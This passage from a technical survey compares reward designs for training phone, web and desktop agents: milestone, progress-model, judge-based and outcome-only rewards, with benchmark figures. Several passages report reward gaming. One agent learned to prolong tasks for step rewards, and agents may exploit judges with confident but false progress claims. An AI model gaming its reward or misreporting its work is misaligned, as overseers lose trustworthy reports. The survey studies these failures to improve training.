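The main argument for matching text is speed. The 500 comparisons took 11 seconds with text matching and 780 seconds with GPT-4o. An epoch of training took 188 seconds with ADMIRE, 167 with an outcome reward and 388 with the process reward. *OS-Themis* (2026) describes a slower but safer alternative, where a model compares the screens before and after the action.

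A single list of milestones also can't represent several good routes at once, and *StainFlow* (Hao, Hao and colleagues, 2026) criticizes ADMIRE and similar systems for this. An agent that reaches the goal through a search, a share menu or a list of recent items may get too little credit because the milestones describe another route. ADMIRE can replace its list with a better one, but agents that take the older route then lose credit.

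### Finding what successful runs have in common

*ProgRM* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) finds the important steps by comparing successful runs. It uses the longest common subsequence, the longest series of actions that appears in two runs in the same order, even if other actions come in between.

Suppose two runs have bookmarked an article about bicycle repair:

- **Run A:** tap Search, type "fix a bike," open the article, scroll down, tap Bookmark.
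- **Run B:** open the menu, go back, tap Search, type "fix a bike," open the article, tap Bookmark.

The longest common subsequence consists of tapping Search, typing the words, opening the article and tapping Bookmark. It leaves out the scroll and the visit to the menu. Its length divided by that of the shorter run is 4/5, or 0.8. This is above the threshold of 0.6, so the program treats the runs as versions of the same route and saves the four steps as a *recipe*. Successful runs that differ more get recipes of their own, so one task can have several valid routes.

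To label a new run, the program picks the recipe that the run completes most fully. Progress rises by an equal amount at each recipe step and stays level in between. Here are the labels for a failed run that ends with the wrong button:

| Action | Recipe step | Progress | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tap Search | 1 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| Type "fix a bike" | 2 | 0.50 | 0.25 |
| Scroll down | none | 0.50 | 0 |
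| Open the article | 3 | 0.75 | 0.25 |
| Tap Share | none | 0.75 | 0 |

These labels train a 7-billion-parameter model to predict progress from the instruction, the earlier actions and the current screen. During reinforcement learning, the agent's reward at each step is the change in predicted progress. A useless scroll should therefore earn about 0, whereas under ADMIRE it would still earn k/K in a failed run.

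Successful runs can share a step that isn't necessary. If they all close the same optional pop-up, closing it becomes a milestone. Adding successful runs that skip this step would fix the problem, but a difficult task may have only one or two successful runs to compare.

Zhang and colleagues tested ProgRM on tasks in the WikiHow app. Their earlier platform, Mobile-Env, already had hand-written milestones for these tasks, so they could train one progress model on recipe labels and another on those milestones.

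| Training | Success rate | Tasks completed out of 150 |
|---|---|---|
| Imitating successful runs | 56.0% | 84 |
| Then outcome reward model | 58.7% | 88 |
| Then ProgRM with recipes | 59.3% | 89 |
| Then ProgRM with hand-written milestones | 62.0% | 93 |

The recipes beat the outcome model by one task, and the hand-written milestones beat the recipes by four. This is the reverse of ADMIRE's result on AndroidWorld, though again the margin is small. The recipe-trained model's progress estimates were off by an average of 0.126 at key steps, compared with 0.036 for the model trained on hand-written milestones. But the hand-written milestones also defined the correct answer in this test, which gave the model trained on them an advantage.

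The progress models were clearly better at recognizing success. The outcome model wrongly accepted failures in 22% of all test runs, compared with 7.3% for the recipe version and 1.3% for the version with hand-written milestones. Going by the figures, however, each model seems to have judged the agent it had trained, so some of the outcome model's errors may come from an agent that had learned to exploit it. The recipe version also made serious mistakes, in some runs giving a high score to an agent that had pressed thumbs-down when the task called for thumbs-up.

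### Merging runs into a tree

*TGPO* (Chen, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) combines saved runs of a web task into a tree and uses it to measure detours. Two pages count as the same state if their web addresses match and either their screenshots are identical or the agent has taken the same effective actions since the address last changed. Each branch from a state is an action the agent took there in at least one run.

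Merging the runs exposes contradictory outcome labels. The same click on the same page is labeled right in a run that succeeded and wrong in one that failed at a later step. Chen and colleagues found such conflicts in 39% of the labels for one dataset and 27% for another.

The tree also supplies a reward based on distance:

R = L / (steps taken so far + fewest steps still needed)

L is the smallest number of steps from start to goal, and the program uses the tree to estimate how many steps remain. Suppose L is 5. An agent that has taken three useful steps needs two more, so it gets 5/(3 + 2), or 1. If it also made a two-step detour, it has taken five steps and still needs two, so it gets 5/(5 + 2), or about 0.71.

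This ratio measures efficiency rather than progress, since an agent on the shortest route scores 1 from start to finish. Chen and colleagues multiply the ratio by a number between 2 and 5. They then add 1 point if a vision-language model confirms that the action had its expected effect, add 1 for a valid format, and subtract 1 if the agent goes in a circle.

Training compares actions that different runs took from the same state and makes the higher-scoring one more likely. To emphasize important decisions, the method weights each comparison by the difference in reward divided by the standard deviation of the rewards at that state. If a state has only two branches, the standard deviation is always half the difference, so the weight is always 2. The weighting can therefore distinguish important decisions from minor ones only at states with at least three branches.

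On 300 tasks from real websites, a 14-billion-parameter model succeeded 38.4% of the time with TGPO and 34.0% with DPO, a standard method that also learns from pairs of actions. The DPO pairs came from the same tree but without TGPO's weighting. The clearest test of the tree itself used KTO, which learns from actions labeled good or bad. Replacing labels for whole runs with labels from the tree raised KTO's success rate from 27.1% to 34.4%, and from 72.9% to 77.6% on 50 shopping tasks with a larger model.

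### Milestones written before the first success

A model can also propose milestones without seeing a successful run. Wang and colleagues gave Gemini 2.5 Pro only the instruction and the starting page for each web task, and had it divide the task into subgoals, their term for milestones. To find the total of an invoice, for example, the agent has to open the invoices section, search for the invoice number, open the invoice and read the total.

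They still needed successful runs to turn the subgoals into a reward. A model finds the step at which each run completed each subgoal, and the program raises progress evenly between those steps. In the paper's example, a successful run has three subgoals and ends at step 9. It completes the first at step 2 and the second at step 4, so progress is 0.33 at step 2, 0.5 at step 3 and 0.67 at step 4. Progress then rises evenly to 1 at step 9.

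A second model learns to predict these labels, and the agent earns 0.3 times the change in the prediction. The straight line gives the agent feedback at every step, but unlike ProgRM's level sections, it also gives credit for a detour between two subgoals.

The method, MiRA, raised the success rate of Gemma 3, a 12-billion-parameter model, to 43.0% on the 165 tasks of WebArena-Lite. WebRL, an earlier method that uses outcome rewards, reached 35.1% with the same model. Without the progress reward, MiRA leveled off at about 35%, averaged over three trials. The gap of about eight points, or 13 tasks, is the largest direct evidence here for a milestone reward on computer tasks.

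Agents trained with MiRA got stuck in the middle of a task in about 21% of attempts, compared with 33% after imitation alone. But they stopped on a wrong answer or page more often, in about 31% of attempts. The subgoals helped them get further but did not train them to check the result.

Wang and colleagues also found that runs that completed every subgoal succeeded 79% of the time. But only 60% of successful runs completed every subgoal, because some took another valid route. The share of subgoals completed worked better as a gradual score. A randomly chosen successful run had a higher share than a randomly chosen failed run about 84% of the time. This is a reason to be wary of rules that require every milestone in a fixed order, as ADMIRE's pointer does.

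### The first success has to come from somewhere

ADMIRE had milestones for 83.8% of its tasks after 100 epochs and for 92.7% by the end of training. Because a task gets milestones only after the agent completes it, the tasks that most need a dense reward get one last, and the 7.3% that the agent never completed never got one.

The method helps most with tasks that the agent completes occasionally. If each attempt has a 2% chance of success, about 85% of groups of eight attempts contain no success, but the first success comes after 50 attempts on average. Milestones from that run can then be used to rank the failures in every later group. If the chance of success is zero, there is never a successful run to take milestones from.

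Estimating the value of intermediate steps doesn't solve this problem if the estimates also depend on successes. *What Can You Do When You Have Zero Rewards During RL?* (2025) tested two methods that score a step by having the model try to finish the task from there several times. The test problem wasn't a computer task. The model never solved it, so every score was zero and the model learned nothing from either method, even with about five times as much training time. Both methods worked on an easier version that the model could already solve about 20% of the time.

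A model can list subgoals in advance for a task that nobody has completed, which avoids part of the problem. But Wang and colleagues train their progress model on successful runs, and they acknowledge that the reward gives no guidance if the agent can't reach the first subgoal.

A stronger model can supply some of the missing successes. *MAG* (Gan, Wei and colleagues, 2026) trained a 9-billion-parameter agent to complete web tasks while writing instructions for users. After learning to imitate demonstrations for almost all of the training tasks, the agent succeeded on only 6.9% of the test tasks. Ten attempts to improve it with GRPO, some with reward shaping or easier starting tasks, produced no lasting gain.

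The researchers then had GPT-5.5 try each of the 407 training tasks twice and saved its successful runs, which covered 139 tasks. Adding one or two of these runs to the agent's own groups raised the number of test tasks it solved from 12 to 23, a success rate of 13.2%. Gan and colleagues did not extract milestones from the saved runs, although a system like ADMIRE could. GPT-5.5 had no successful runs on the other 268 training tasks.

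An agent can occasionally find a first success without a teacher. *Shockingly Simple Self-retrospection Improves Agentic Models Without RL* (2026) describes training a model on reviews it writes of its own failed attempts. A 4-billion-parameter model had failed all 64 attempts at certain software-repair tasks. After 40 updates on a single task, it succeeded 1.75% of the time on one and 3.29% on another. Those rates are low, but one success is enough to start a list of milestones.

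If agents haven't solved a task, a person has to complete it once. Zhang and colleagues did this for ProgRM, writing out a successful run by hand wherever their agents had found none. The recording can also supply a step limit, but it shows only one route, so the milestones will favor that route until the agent finds another.

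## Can a model score each step in place of written rules?

A model can score steps in any app without anyone writing a test for it. In most experiments so far, agents trained on such scores did better than agents trained on outcome rewards or on matches with a recorded action. But the scores are often wrong. On a set of desktop steps chosen to be hard to judge, the best accuracy in the studies below is 81%, and the models are more likely to accept a bad step than to reject a good one.

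### What the judge sees and returns

Lu, Zhong and colleagues (2025), in *STEVE*, present their process reward model as a replacement for handcrafted reward functions. They prompt GPT-4o to judge each step that an agent takes in Windows:

yₜ = V(xₜ, {rₜ, aₜ}, xₜ₊₁)

Here V is the judge, xₜ is the screen before the action, rₜ is the agent's reasoning, aₜ is the action and xₜ₊₁ is the screen afterwards. The result yₜ is a label, either good or bad. The prompt also contains the user's instruction, and a red box on the screenshot marks where the agent clicked.

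The judge first decides whether the action makes sense for the task and then whether it had the expected effect. In one of the prompt's examples, the agent means to open `example.txt`, but the red box surrounds the Pictures folder and the next screen shows that folder's contents. The action made sense, but the click missed. In another, the agent types "latest iPhone" into eBay's search box when the results are already on the screen. The typing works, so a written test of the search box would accept it, but the agent should have opened one of the results.

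The labels don't require code for each task, so Lu and colleagues were able to use language models to generate over 4,000 tasks. OSWorld reports two hours of work per evaluation, and at that rate, writing tests for that many tasks would take about 8,000 hours. Lu and colleagues collected 4,820 attempts and trained a 7-billion-parameter model on the labeled steps with KTO, which learns from actions marked good or bad. KTO doesn't need a good and a bad action from the same screen, and such pairs are hard to find when every attempt takes a different path.

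The agent trained on step labels completed 14.2% of the 154 tasks in WinAgentArena, a Windows benchmark with handwritten success tests. An agent trained only to imitate actions completed 7.1%, so the step labels added about 11 successes. Labels for whole runs might have produced some of the same gain, but Lu and colleagues didn't train an agent on them.

GPT-4o's labels matched those of human labelers 92.3% of the time for actions that counted as good in the first seven steps of a run. Agreement fell later in the run, where an action's value depends more on earlier steps that the two screenshots don't show.

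### Scoring actions that the agent never carries out

*PRO-CUA* (He, Yang and colleagues, 2026) uses a judge to solve the main problem with matching recorded actions, which is that correct alternatives count as mistakes. Training alternates between two stages. In the first, the agent attempts 256 web tasks and saves every screen it reaches. In the second, it proposes several next actions for each saved screen, the judge scores each action 1 or 0, and GRPO updates the agent. Over ten rounds, the agent practices on screens that its own mistakes led to, which expert recordings rarely contain.

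In the earlier expense form example, the recorded step is a click on the title field. A correct judge would accept a click on either field and reject a click on Cancel.

| Proposed action | Number of proposals | Advantage from matching the recording | Advantage from a correct judge |
|---|---|---|---|
| Click the title field | 2 | +1.73 | +0.58 |
| Click the amount field | 4 | −0.58 | +0.58 |
| Click Cancel | 2 | −0.58 | −1.73 |

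In the second stage, the agent never carries out the proposed actions, which saves the time of loading pages. The judge has to predict whether an action would help from the instruction, the earlier actions, the proposed action and the current screenshot with the target marked. It gets no screenshot from after the action, so it can't detect a button that doesn't respond.

The researchers compared this with a reward for matching the actions in the agent's own successful runs. These are success rates in percent on three sets of live web tasks:

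| Model and training | WebVoyager | Mind2Web-Live | Online-Mind2Web |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4B, untrained | 27.5 | 18.1 | 16.7 |
| 4B, matching | 34.7 | 27.8 | 29.9 |
| 4B, judge | 42.4 | 34.7 | 28.8 |
| 8B, untrained | 25.6 | 20.8 | 12.2 |
| 8B, matching | 33.8 | 25.0 | 26.2 |
| 8B, judge | 43.2 | 30.6 | 28.2 |

The judge did better in five of the six comparisons. Most of the gain seems to come from the extra training data rather than from better scores. When both methods used only screens from successful runs, the smaller model reached 34.7% on WebVoyager with matching and 36.6% to 36.8% with a judge. It reached 42.4% when the judge also scored screens from failed runs, which have no correct action to match.

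A small judge worked about as well as a stronger one in that restricted test. Qwen3-VL-4B gave an average reward above 0.7 and GPT-5-mini about 0.5, but the agents trained with them differed by only 0.2 points. GRPO subtracts the group's mean reward, so a judge that scores too high can still be useful if it ranks some proposals above others.

GPT-5 decided which runs counted as successes in all of these results, so the success rates contain some judging errors of their own.

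### Step rewards in live iPhone apps

In *Online Dense Reinforcement Learning with Planning-Grounding Agent for UI Navigation*, Duan, Gatmiry and colleagues (2026) trained an agent at Apple on real iOS apps, using up to 512 virtual devices at once. An 8-billion-parameter planner describes the next step in words, and a separate model finds the place to tap. Only the planner learns from rewards. Gemini-3.5-Flash judges each step from the screens before and after it, the plan and the history. Gemini-3.1-Pro judges the whole run from its last three screenshots, the list of actions and the verdicts on each step.

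| Step reward | Amount | Outcome reward | Amount |
|---|---|---|---|
| Progress towards the goal | +1 | Task complete, and the agent says so | +2 |
| No progress, or a plan that doesn't fit the screen | 0 | Correct up to an outside barrier, such as a CAPTCHA | +0.5 |
| Empty or cut-off plan | −1 | Out of steps | −0.75 |
| Acting after the task is complete | −2 | False claim of completion | −1 |
| | | Unreadable or empty final output | −2 |

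An earlier version used GRPO and gave 1 point for each good step and 10 for completing the task, with no discounting or penalties. The agent learned to prolong its tasks. An agent that finishes in eight good steps earns 18 points, while one that takes 30 plausible steps and never finishes earns 30. This can happen even if the judge scores every step correctly. The flight form reward, which gave credit for correct fields after every action, had the same fault.

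The final version discounts the step rewards by half at each step but leaves the outcome reward undiscounted:

return from step t = R_T + Σₖ (1/2)ᵏ⁻ᵗ rₖ

R_T is the outcome reward and rₖ is the reward for step k, with k running from t to the end. The step rewards can't add up to more than 1 + 1/2 + 1/4 + …, or 2, however long the run is. Counting from its first step, the agent that finishes in eight steps now gets about 3.99, and the one that stalls gets about 1.25. Because the outcome reward isn't discounted, an early step in a long, successful run still gets full credit for the result. A loop can still earn something because this isn't potential-based shaping, but the limit keeps that amount small.

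The final version also added penalties and replaced GRPO with PPO. Duan and colleagues don't report a run that changes the discount alone, so it isn't clear how much of the improvement came from discounting.

| Training | UINavBench (real iOS apps) | AndroidWorld | iOSWorld (synthetic iOS apps) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Imitation only | 16.7% | 4.7% | 4.5% |
| PPO, outcome reward | 21.6% | 19.8% | 7.5% |
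| PPO, step and outcome rewards | 32.4% | 32.8% | 2.3% |

The AndroidWorld result is the most convincing, because handwritten tests decide success there and can't share the errors of the judges used in training. AndroidWorld also uses a different operating system from the one on which the agent was trained with these rewards. On UINavBench, the agent tied with Gemini-3.1-Pro, one of the models that had judged it.

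On iOSWorld, the agent completed three of 133 tasks, down from six before reinforcement learning. Duan and colleagues noticed that later versions of the agent sometimes searched for a made-up app by name, found a real app with a similar name and tried to install it. A variant called GiGPPO also gives the critic the return from the most similar screen in another attempt. It completed 9.8% of tasks on iOSWorld and did slightly worse than PPO on the other two benchmarks.

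Judging single steps doesn't always help: in the ADMIRE experiments, it did worse than an outcome reward on AndroidWorld with the larger model.

### Steps whose value shows only later

Suppose an agent has to text Ana the total from a receipt. Opening the receipt doesn't change the phone's data, and whether that step helped becomes clear only when the agent types the total into a message, perhaps ten steps later. A judge given only the screens just before and after the step can't determine whether the agent opened the right receipt.

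Hao and colleagues designed StainFlow for such cases. A model first lists the items in the instruction that a screenshot could show, such as the receipt, the total and Ana's name. Each item gets a number called a stain. If the item is on the screen, its stain equals the model's confidence that it is there. Otherwise the stain is multiplied at each step by 0.5, or by 0.8 for lasting items such as the app itself. The total might have a stain of 1 when the receipt is on the screen, 0.5 one step later, 0.25 after that, and 1 again when the agent types it.

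A high or changing stain marks a step as a candidate for closer checking. The judge then receives screenshots from anywhere in the run where the same item was prominent, so it can compare the receipt with the message. The reward for a step is

r = 0.4p + 0.6k

where p is the weighted average of the stains and k is 1 if the judge confirms that the step made new progress. Suppose the total and Ana's name have equal weights and stains of 1 and 0.25. The step earns 0.25 without confirmation and 0.85 with it.

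The first and last screenshots that StainFlow linked to a candidate were usually more than ten steps apart on average, and more than seven on web tasks. These distances partly reflect the method's settings. The published threshold for a changing stain is zero, so even an item that is fading from memory can link a step to the others.

In AndroidWorld, an 8-billion-parameter agent succeeded on 48.3% of tasks untrained, 54.3% after training with an outcome reward, and 62.3% when StainFlow was added to that reward. In a comparison with a smaller judge, replacing the linked screenshots with the steps immediately before and after reduced the number of completed tasks by about three out of 116. ADMIRE reached 57.8%, but this was a simplified version that gave 1 for a milestone step and 0 for any other step.

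Shang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Adaptive-Group Process Rewards for GUI Agents*, wait until the run is over and divide it into groups of steps that served the same subgoal, going by what the agent wrote as it worked. The judge then rates each action on whether it worked and whether it helped the subgoal, with the later steps of the group in view. It rates each group in the same way against the whole task. A fixed table turns the ratings into scores from 0 to 1, and the reward is the product:

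step reward = action score × group score

An action's reward is its own score multiplied by its group's score. A useful, efficient action scores 0.8, so it earns 0.64 in a group that also scores 0.8. If the agent neatly formats the wrong column of a spreadsheet, each action may score 0.8, but the group scores 0 because the actions damaged the file, so each earns 0.

Shang and colleagues standardize the step rewards separately from the outcome rewards and add half of the result to the GRPO advantage. The step rewards can therefore still rank the actions when every attempt in a group fails, but GRPO doesn't scale them up to full strength.

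A 7-billion-parameter agent was trained and tested on tasks from three OSWorld programs (Chrome, a spreadsheet editor and a presentation editor). Averaged over three runs, its success rate was 22.6% before this training, 30.4% after training with only an outcome reward, and 34.5% after training with both outcome and step rewards.

### How often are the judges right?

*CUARewardBench* (2025) contains 272 complete runs and 346 single steps from OSWorld tasks, all labeled by people, covering ten kinds of desktop software and seven agents. The steps were chosen to be hard to judge. The good ones are useful but not obvious, and the bad ones look reasonable. The annotators mostly left out steps that were merely unnecessary. In the original experiments, the best single judge, GLM-4.5V, correctly judged 82.0% of the runs and 67.9% of the steps. Accepting every step would have been correct for 53%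 of them.

Shang and colleagues later tested newer judges on the same steps:

| Judge | Correct verdicts | Good steps accepted | Bad steps accepted |
|---|---|---|---|
| GLM-4.5V | 67.9% | 89.0% | 55.5% |
| GPT-5, lenient prompt | 77.7% | 92.3% | 38.4% |
| GPT-5, strict prompt | 74.9% | 64.8% | 14.0% |
| Qwen3.6-27B with adaptive groups | 81.3% | 87.8% | 26.1% |

The subgoal grouping made more difference than the choice of model. Without it, Qwen3.6-27B was right 67.3% or 70.8% of the time, depending on the prompt. Replacing the subgoal groups with fixed windows of five screenshots lowered accuracy from 81.3% to 73.7%.

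The results are much weaker on CUAStepBench, which labels every step of a run. Shang and colleagues' system found 57% of the bad steps there, but only 31% of the steps it flagged were bad. Its combined score was still the highest of the systems they compared.

*CUARewardBench* also sorts 53 of GLM-4.5V's wrong verdicts on whole runs by cause. Faulty reasoning accounts for 36% and misread screenshots for 30%. In one run, the agent struck through a line of text but missed the last few characters, and the judge didn't detect the mistake. Another 17% came from misunderstanding the agent's actions and 15% from gaps in knowledge about the software. For example, the judge accepted a run in which the agent magnified the whole screen when the task was to enlarge the text. One error was unavoidable because the task was to compress an image to under 600 KB and no screenshot showed the file's size, which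 a written test could read directly.

Asking several judges and keeping only unanimous verdicts makes the scores more reliable. With three judges, each a different combination of model and prompt, 82% of the accepted steps were good and 85% of the rejected steps were bad. But going by the published rates, the judges agreed on only about 45% of the steps, so more than half would get no reward.

Sun, Cheng and colleagues (2026), in *OSReward*, tested 27 models as judges of 1,019 complete runs from websites, Android, Windows and Ubuntu. Three people labeled each run, and two senior reviewers settled disagreements. The benchmark covers many of the models that researchers use as step judges, though it doesn't score single steps. The best model, Claude Opus 4.8, was right on 89.7% of all runs but only 69.7% of the 284 especially difficult ones, about the same as a judge that always answers "fail."

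In two-thirds of all errors, the judges accepted a task that the agent hadn't finished, partly because they rely heavily on what the agent writes. Removing the agent's text changed 22.7% of verdicts and lowered accuracy by 7.2 points on average, while changing the selection of screenshots made a difference of less than half a point. An agent that confidently reports success can therefore mislead a judge even when the screenshots show that the task is unfinished.

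### What false positives do when progress is rare

Suppose a share p of an agent's steps makes real progress. The judge accepts a share r of those steps and a share f of the others, so f is its false-positive rate. The share of accepted steps that make real progress is then

p · r / (p · r + (1 − p) · f)

On *CUARewardBench*, the adaptive-group judge has an r of 0.878 and an f of 0.261. If an agent takes 1,000 steps and 100 of them make progress, a judge with those rates would accept about 88 of the 100 and 235 of the other 900, so only 27% of the steps it rewards would make progress.

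| Steps that make real progress | Useful share of rewarded steps, f = 26.1% | Useful share of rewarded steps, f = 1% |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 77% | 99% |
| 10% | 27% | 91% |
| 1% | 3% | 47% |

The judge is as good in the bottom row as in the top one, but it has far more chances to accept a useless step. The agent rarely makes progress on the tasks that most need a dense reward, so a judge's rewards are least reliable on those tasks. The benchmark's steps are unusually deceptive, so the true rates for everyday steps may be better or worse than these.

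Training can still succeed with such a judge. On average, a useful step earns 0.88 and a useless one 0.26, so the rewards favor the right action when both appear in a group. The judge causes trouble when all eight proposals for a screen are useless. A perfect judge would give each a 0, and GRPO would make no change. With f at 26.1% and independent errors, this judge has a 91% chance of accepting at least one. If it accepts two, a typical number, each gets an advantage of +1.73, the same as if both were real successes.

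Random errors of this sort largely cancel out over many groups, but repeated ones don't. If the judge always accepts a click on Save while a required field is empty, every update pushes the agent towards that click.

### Splitting a verdict into checked milestones

*OS-Themis* describes a way to lower the false-positive rate by dividing the judgment among four prompted models. The first lists the steps that matter and what each should have changed on the screen. The second compares the screens before and after each of these steps. The third looks for gaps in the list, such as a missing check that the agent saved the file, and can send the list back for revision. The fourth reads the whole exchange and decides whether the run succeeded.

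With Qwen3-VL-235B in all four roles, the system correctly judged 88.0% of 1,409 runs labeled by the benchmarks' own tests. Its published scores imply that it accepted about 6% of failed runs. The same model accepted about 12% of them when it judged each run from the last two screenshots. If one run in ten succeeds, 59% of the runs the system accepts are real successes, compared with 40% when the model judges from the last two screenshots.

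Removing the third model lowered the share of accepted runs that had really succeeded from 92.8% to 85.7%. Checking every step instead of selected ones lowered it to 79.7%, apparently because many small successes hid the one failure that mattered. When a run had to pass every milestone to count as a success, the system recognized only 5% of the successful runs. Agents often fail at a step and recover, so a failed milestone is weak evidence that the whole task failed.

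When used as a single reward at the end of each AndroidWorld run, the system raised an 8-billion-parameter agent's success rate from 47.6% to 54.7%, compared with 51.7% for the simpler judge. Hao and colleagues used a different training setup and turned the milestones into step rewards for their comparison. The agent trained with those rewards reached 60.3%, about two tasks behind StainFlow.

### Choosing between a test and a judge

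Written tests take hours per task to create and fail on cases their author didn't foresee, such as a quick-add box that skips the form. But a person can read a test, find its mistake and fix it for every later run, and a test can check things that screenshots don't show, such as a file's size or a database's contents. A model judge doesn't need a test written for each task, and it can accept a route that nobody planned for. However, its mistakes are harder to find and its verdicts are less stable. In *OSReward*, 6% to 9% of verdicts changed when the same judge scored the same run twice.

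Sun and colleagues found that even the best model judges disagreed with existing benchmarks' written tests on about a quarter of verdicts for desktop tasks. The fault may lie with the judge, the test or an ambiguous task, so neither the judge nor the test can simply serve as the standard for the other.

Cost also limits how often a designer can use a strong judge. Judging the 1,019 runs in *OSReward* once with Claude Opus 4.8 cost about $100, or 10 cents per run, and scoring every step separately would take many more calls. Sun and colleagues trained a 35-billion-parameter judge, OS-Shepherd, which was right on 85.6% of all runs and 62.7% of the hard ones. They report that their judges cost one-thirtieth to one-sixtieth as much as the leading models.

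An agent in training may also learn to exploit its judge. *OS-Themis* warns that an agent could find screens or actions that a model mistakes for success, but doesn't measure how often this happens. Because the judges rely on the agent's own text, one easy way may be to describe progress convincingly without making any. A benchmark can't rule this out, because its runs come from agents that weren't training against the judge. To detect it, the designer would have to label a sample of steps by hand at several points during training and check whether the judge's false-positive rate is rising.

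Model scoring can also be combined with written tests. StainFlow and the adaptive-group system use a model to score steps but keep a separate outcome reward, which on AndroidWorld and OSWorld comes from written tests. A scoring mistake can then give a step too much credit, but it can't make a failed run count as a success. PRO-CUA lacks this safeguard because its updates depend only on the step scores, but it can train on tasks that have no written test.

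## When can stepwise rewards be left out?

An agent can learn from outcome rewards alone if it already completes the task sometimes and the designer can run enough attempts to include some of those successes. Several phone and desktop agents have met both conditions since 2025, usually after learning from demonstrations. Agents built on small models often don't meet them on long tasks.

### The case for rewarding only the result

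A stepwise reward for the expense task described earlier needs 11 tests and 11 reward amounts. An outcome reward needs only one database query and no tuning, and it gives credit for any route to the result.

An outcome reward also gives the agent less to exploit. Retyping a date, waiting on a finished form or adding plausible steps to a run earns no reward. But the test can still have gaps. *The Art of Building Verifiers for Computer Use Agents* (2026) mentions an agent that buys a warranty when the user wanted only the product. A test that checks only whether the order includes the product would count this as a success.

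Hu and colleagues cite AlphaGo and AlphaZero as precedents for leaving out stepwise rewards, because both programs surpassed human experts at Go with rewards only for winning or losing. But a program that plays against a copy of itself wins about half its games, so it always has both successes and failures to learn from. An agent learning to fill in a form has no equally weak opponent, so it may fail every attempt and have no successes to learn from.

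### Success rate and group size

GRPO learns from an outcome reward only when a group contains both successes and failures. If each attempt succeeds independently with probability p, the chance of at least one success in n attempts is 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ. The chance of a mixed group is slightly lower, because all the attempts might succeed:

1 − pⁿ − (1 − p)ⁿ

| Success rate per attempt | At least one success in 8 | At least one success in 32 | Attempts needed for an 80% chance of a success |
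|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 0.8% | 3.2% | 1,609 |
| 1% | 7.7% | 27.5% | 161 |
| 5% | 34% | 81% | 32 |
| 20% | 83% | 99.9% | 8 |
| 50% | 99.6% | over 99.9% | 3 |

At a success rate of 5%, making the group of attempts four times as large turns a task that usually gives no training signal into one that usually does. At 0.1%, the designer would need about 1,600 attempts per group for the same result. If each attempt takes six minutes, as in the generated apps of GUI-Genesis, one group takes 161 hours of machine time.

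Pu, Li and colleagues (2026) use this calculation to choose the group size in *Explore More, Drift Less*. They first run the untrained agent on the hardest tasks to estimate p. This pilot has to be fairly large, because an agent with a 5% success rate has about a 36% chance of failing 20 attempts in a row.

Larger groups also make the successes more reliable as examples. When only one run in a group of eight succeeds, every step in that run gets an advantage of +2.65, including any detours. At a 5% success rate, 83% of the groups of eight that contain any success contain only one. For groups of 32, the figure is 40%. Pu and colleagues suggest this is why earlier researchers, who used groups of eight or fewer, found that the hardest tasks harmed training and left them out.

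### Larger groups or partial credit?

Pu and colleagues tested their approach on AppWorld, a benchmark of everyday tasks in nine simulated apps. The agent operates the apps by writing Python code, not through a GUI. The reward was 1 if the final state passed every test and 0 otherwise, and the agent had no demonstrations to learn from. Each update used 32 attempts at each of 90 training tasks, for a total of about 259,000 attempts over 90 updates.

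The success rate of Qwen3-14B, an open 14-billion-parameter model, rose from 32.4% to 83.2% on the standard test tasks and from 19.7% to 66.1% on a harder set that includes apps absent from training. A similar method raised a 9-billion-parameter model's success rate on software repair from 31.3% to 47.9%, although the reward there also included a 0.2-point penalty for producing no usable patch.

The researchers then retrained the AppWorld agent with one setting changed at a time:

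| Change | Effect on success rate, in points |
|---|---|
| Partial credit for the share of final tests passed | −1.8 |
| No KL penalty | −7.0 |
| Hardest tasks left out | −6.0 |
| Groups of 8 instead of 32 | −16.4 |
| Two updates from each batch instead of one | −17.4 |

The experiment suggests that partial credit was unnecessary here. It doesn't show that partial credit does harm, because each result comes from one training run and the 1.8-point difference is only about three of the 168 test tasks. With the smaller groups, the agent also had a quarter as many attempts, which probably explains some of the 16.4-point loss.

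The conditions favored the outcome reward. With the step limit used in training, the untrained model already completed 22.8% of the test tasks. Groups in which every attempt failed disappeared within about ten updates, and after that partial credit could add little. The partial credit also came only at the end of a run, so the comparison doesn't test rewards for individual steps.

Running 259,000 attempts is practical when the agent acts through code in a simulator. The same number would cost about $600,000 on rented phones, at the price Cao and colleagues estimated.

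### Phone and desktop agents trained on outcomes

Two projects at Tsinghua University and Z.AI, the developer of the GLM models, used outcome rewards to train agents on graphical interfaces. *MobileRL* (Xu, Liu and colleagues, 2025) trained phone agents, and *ComputerRL* (Lai, Liu and colleagues, 2025) trained desktop agents. Both started with imitation learning. The table gives success rates in percent.

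| Stage | MobileRL, Qwen 7B, AndroidWorld | MobileRL, GLM 9B, AndroidWorld | ComputerRL, Qwen 14B, OSWorld |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 27.6 | 7.7 | 15.2 |
| After imitation | 56.8 | 66.2 | 31.9 |
| After reinforcement learning | 72.0 | 80.2 | 45.8 |

Imitation accounts for more than half of the improvement in all three columns. The agents were already completing a third to two-thirds of the tasks when the outcome reward was introduced.

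MobileRL gives a failed run a reward of 0. With the settings in the paper, a successful run earns the number of steps in the shortest successful run divided by the number of steps in the run being scored. If the shortest success takes 10 steps, a 20-step success earns 0.5. This rewards shorter successful runs more without using milestones, and it gives GRPO different rewards to compare even when every attempt in a group succeeds.

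Xu and colleagues use two other methods to make better use of rare successes. Replay saves the attempts with the highest advantages and uses them again in later updates. Filtering reduces how often the agent practices a task after two epochs without a success, and eventually removes the task if the failures continue. These are AndroidWorld results for the 7-billion-parameter model, averaged over three test runs:

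| Training | Success rate |
|---|---|
| Imitation only | 56.8% |
| Outcome reward with filtering | 58.5% |
| Outcome reward with filtering and length adjustment | 63.6% |
| Outcome reward with filtering and replay | 69.1% |
| Outcome reward with all three | 71.1% |
| All except filtering | 64.8% |

Training with the outcome reward and only filtering solved about two more tasks out of 116, then collapsed after about 30 updates. Most of the total gain depended on replay and the length adjustment.

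Filtering helped the MobileRL agent, while leaving out the hardest tasks hurt the AppWorld agent. Limited training time may explain the difference. One hundred updates of MobileRL took over 40 hours, and without filtering the agent's reward was still rising when training stopped. Dropping hopeless tasks can help when machine time is limited, but the agent then gets no practice on the tasks that most need a dense reward.

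The AndroidWorld scores also come from tasks similar to those used in training. Xu and colleagues made their 2,000 training tasks from the benchmark's templates, changing details such as names and starting conditions, and removed exact duplicates of the test tasks.

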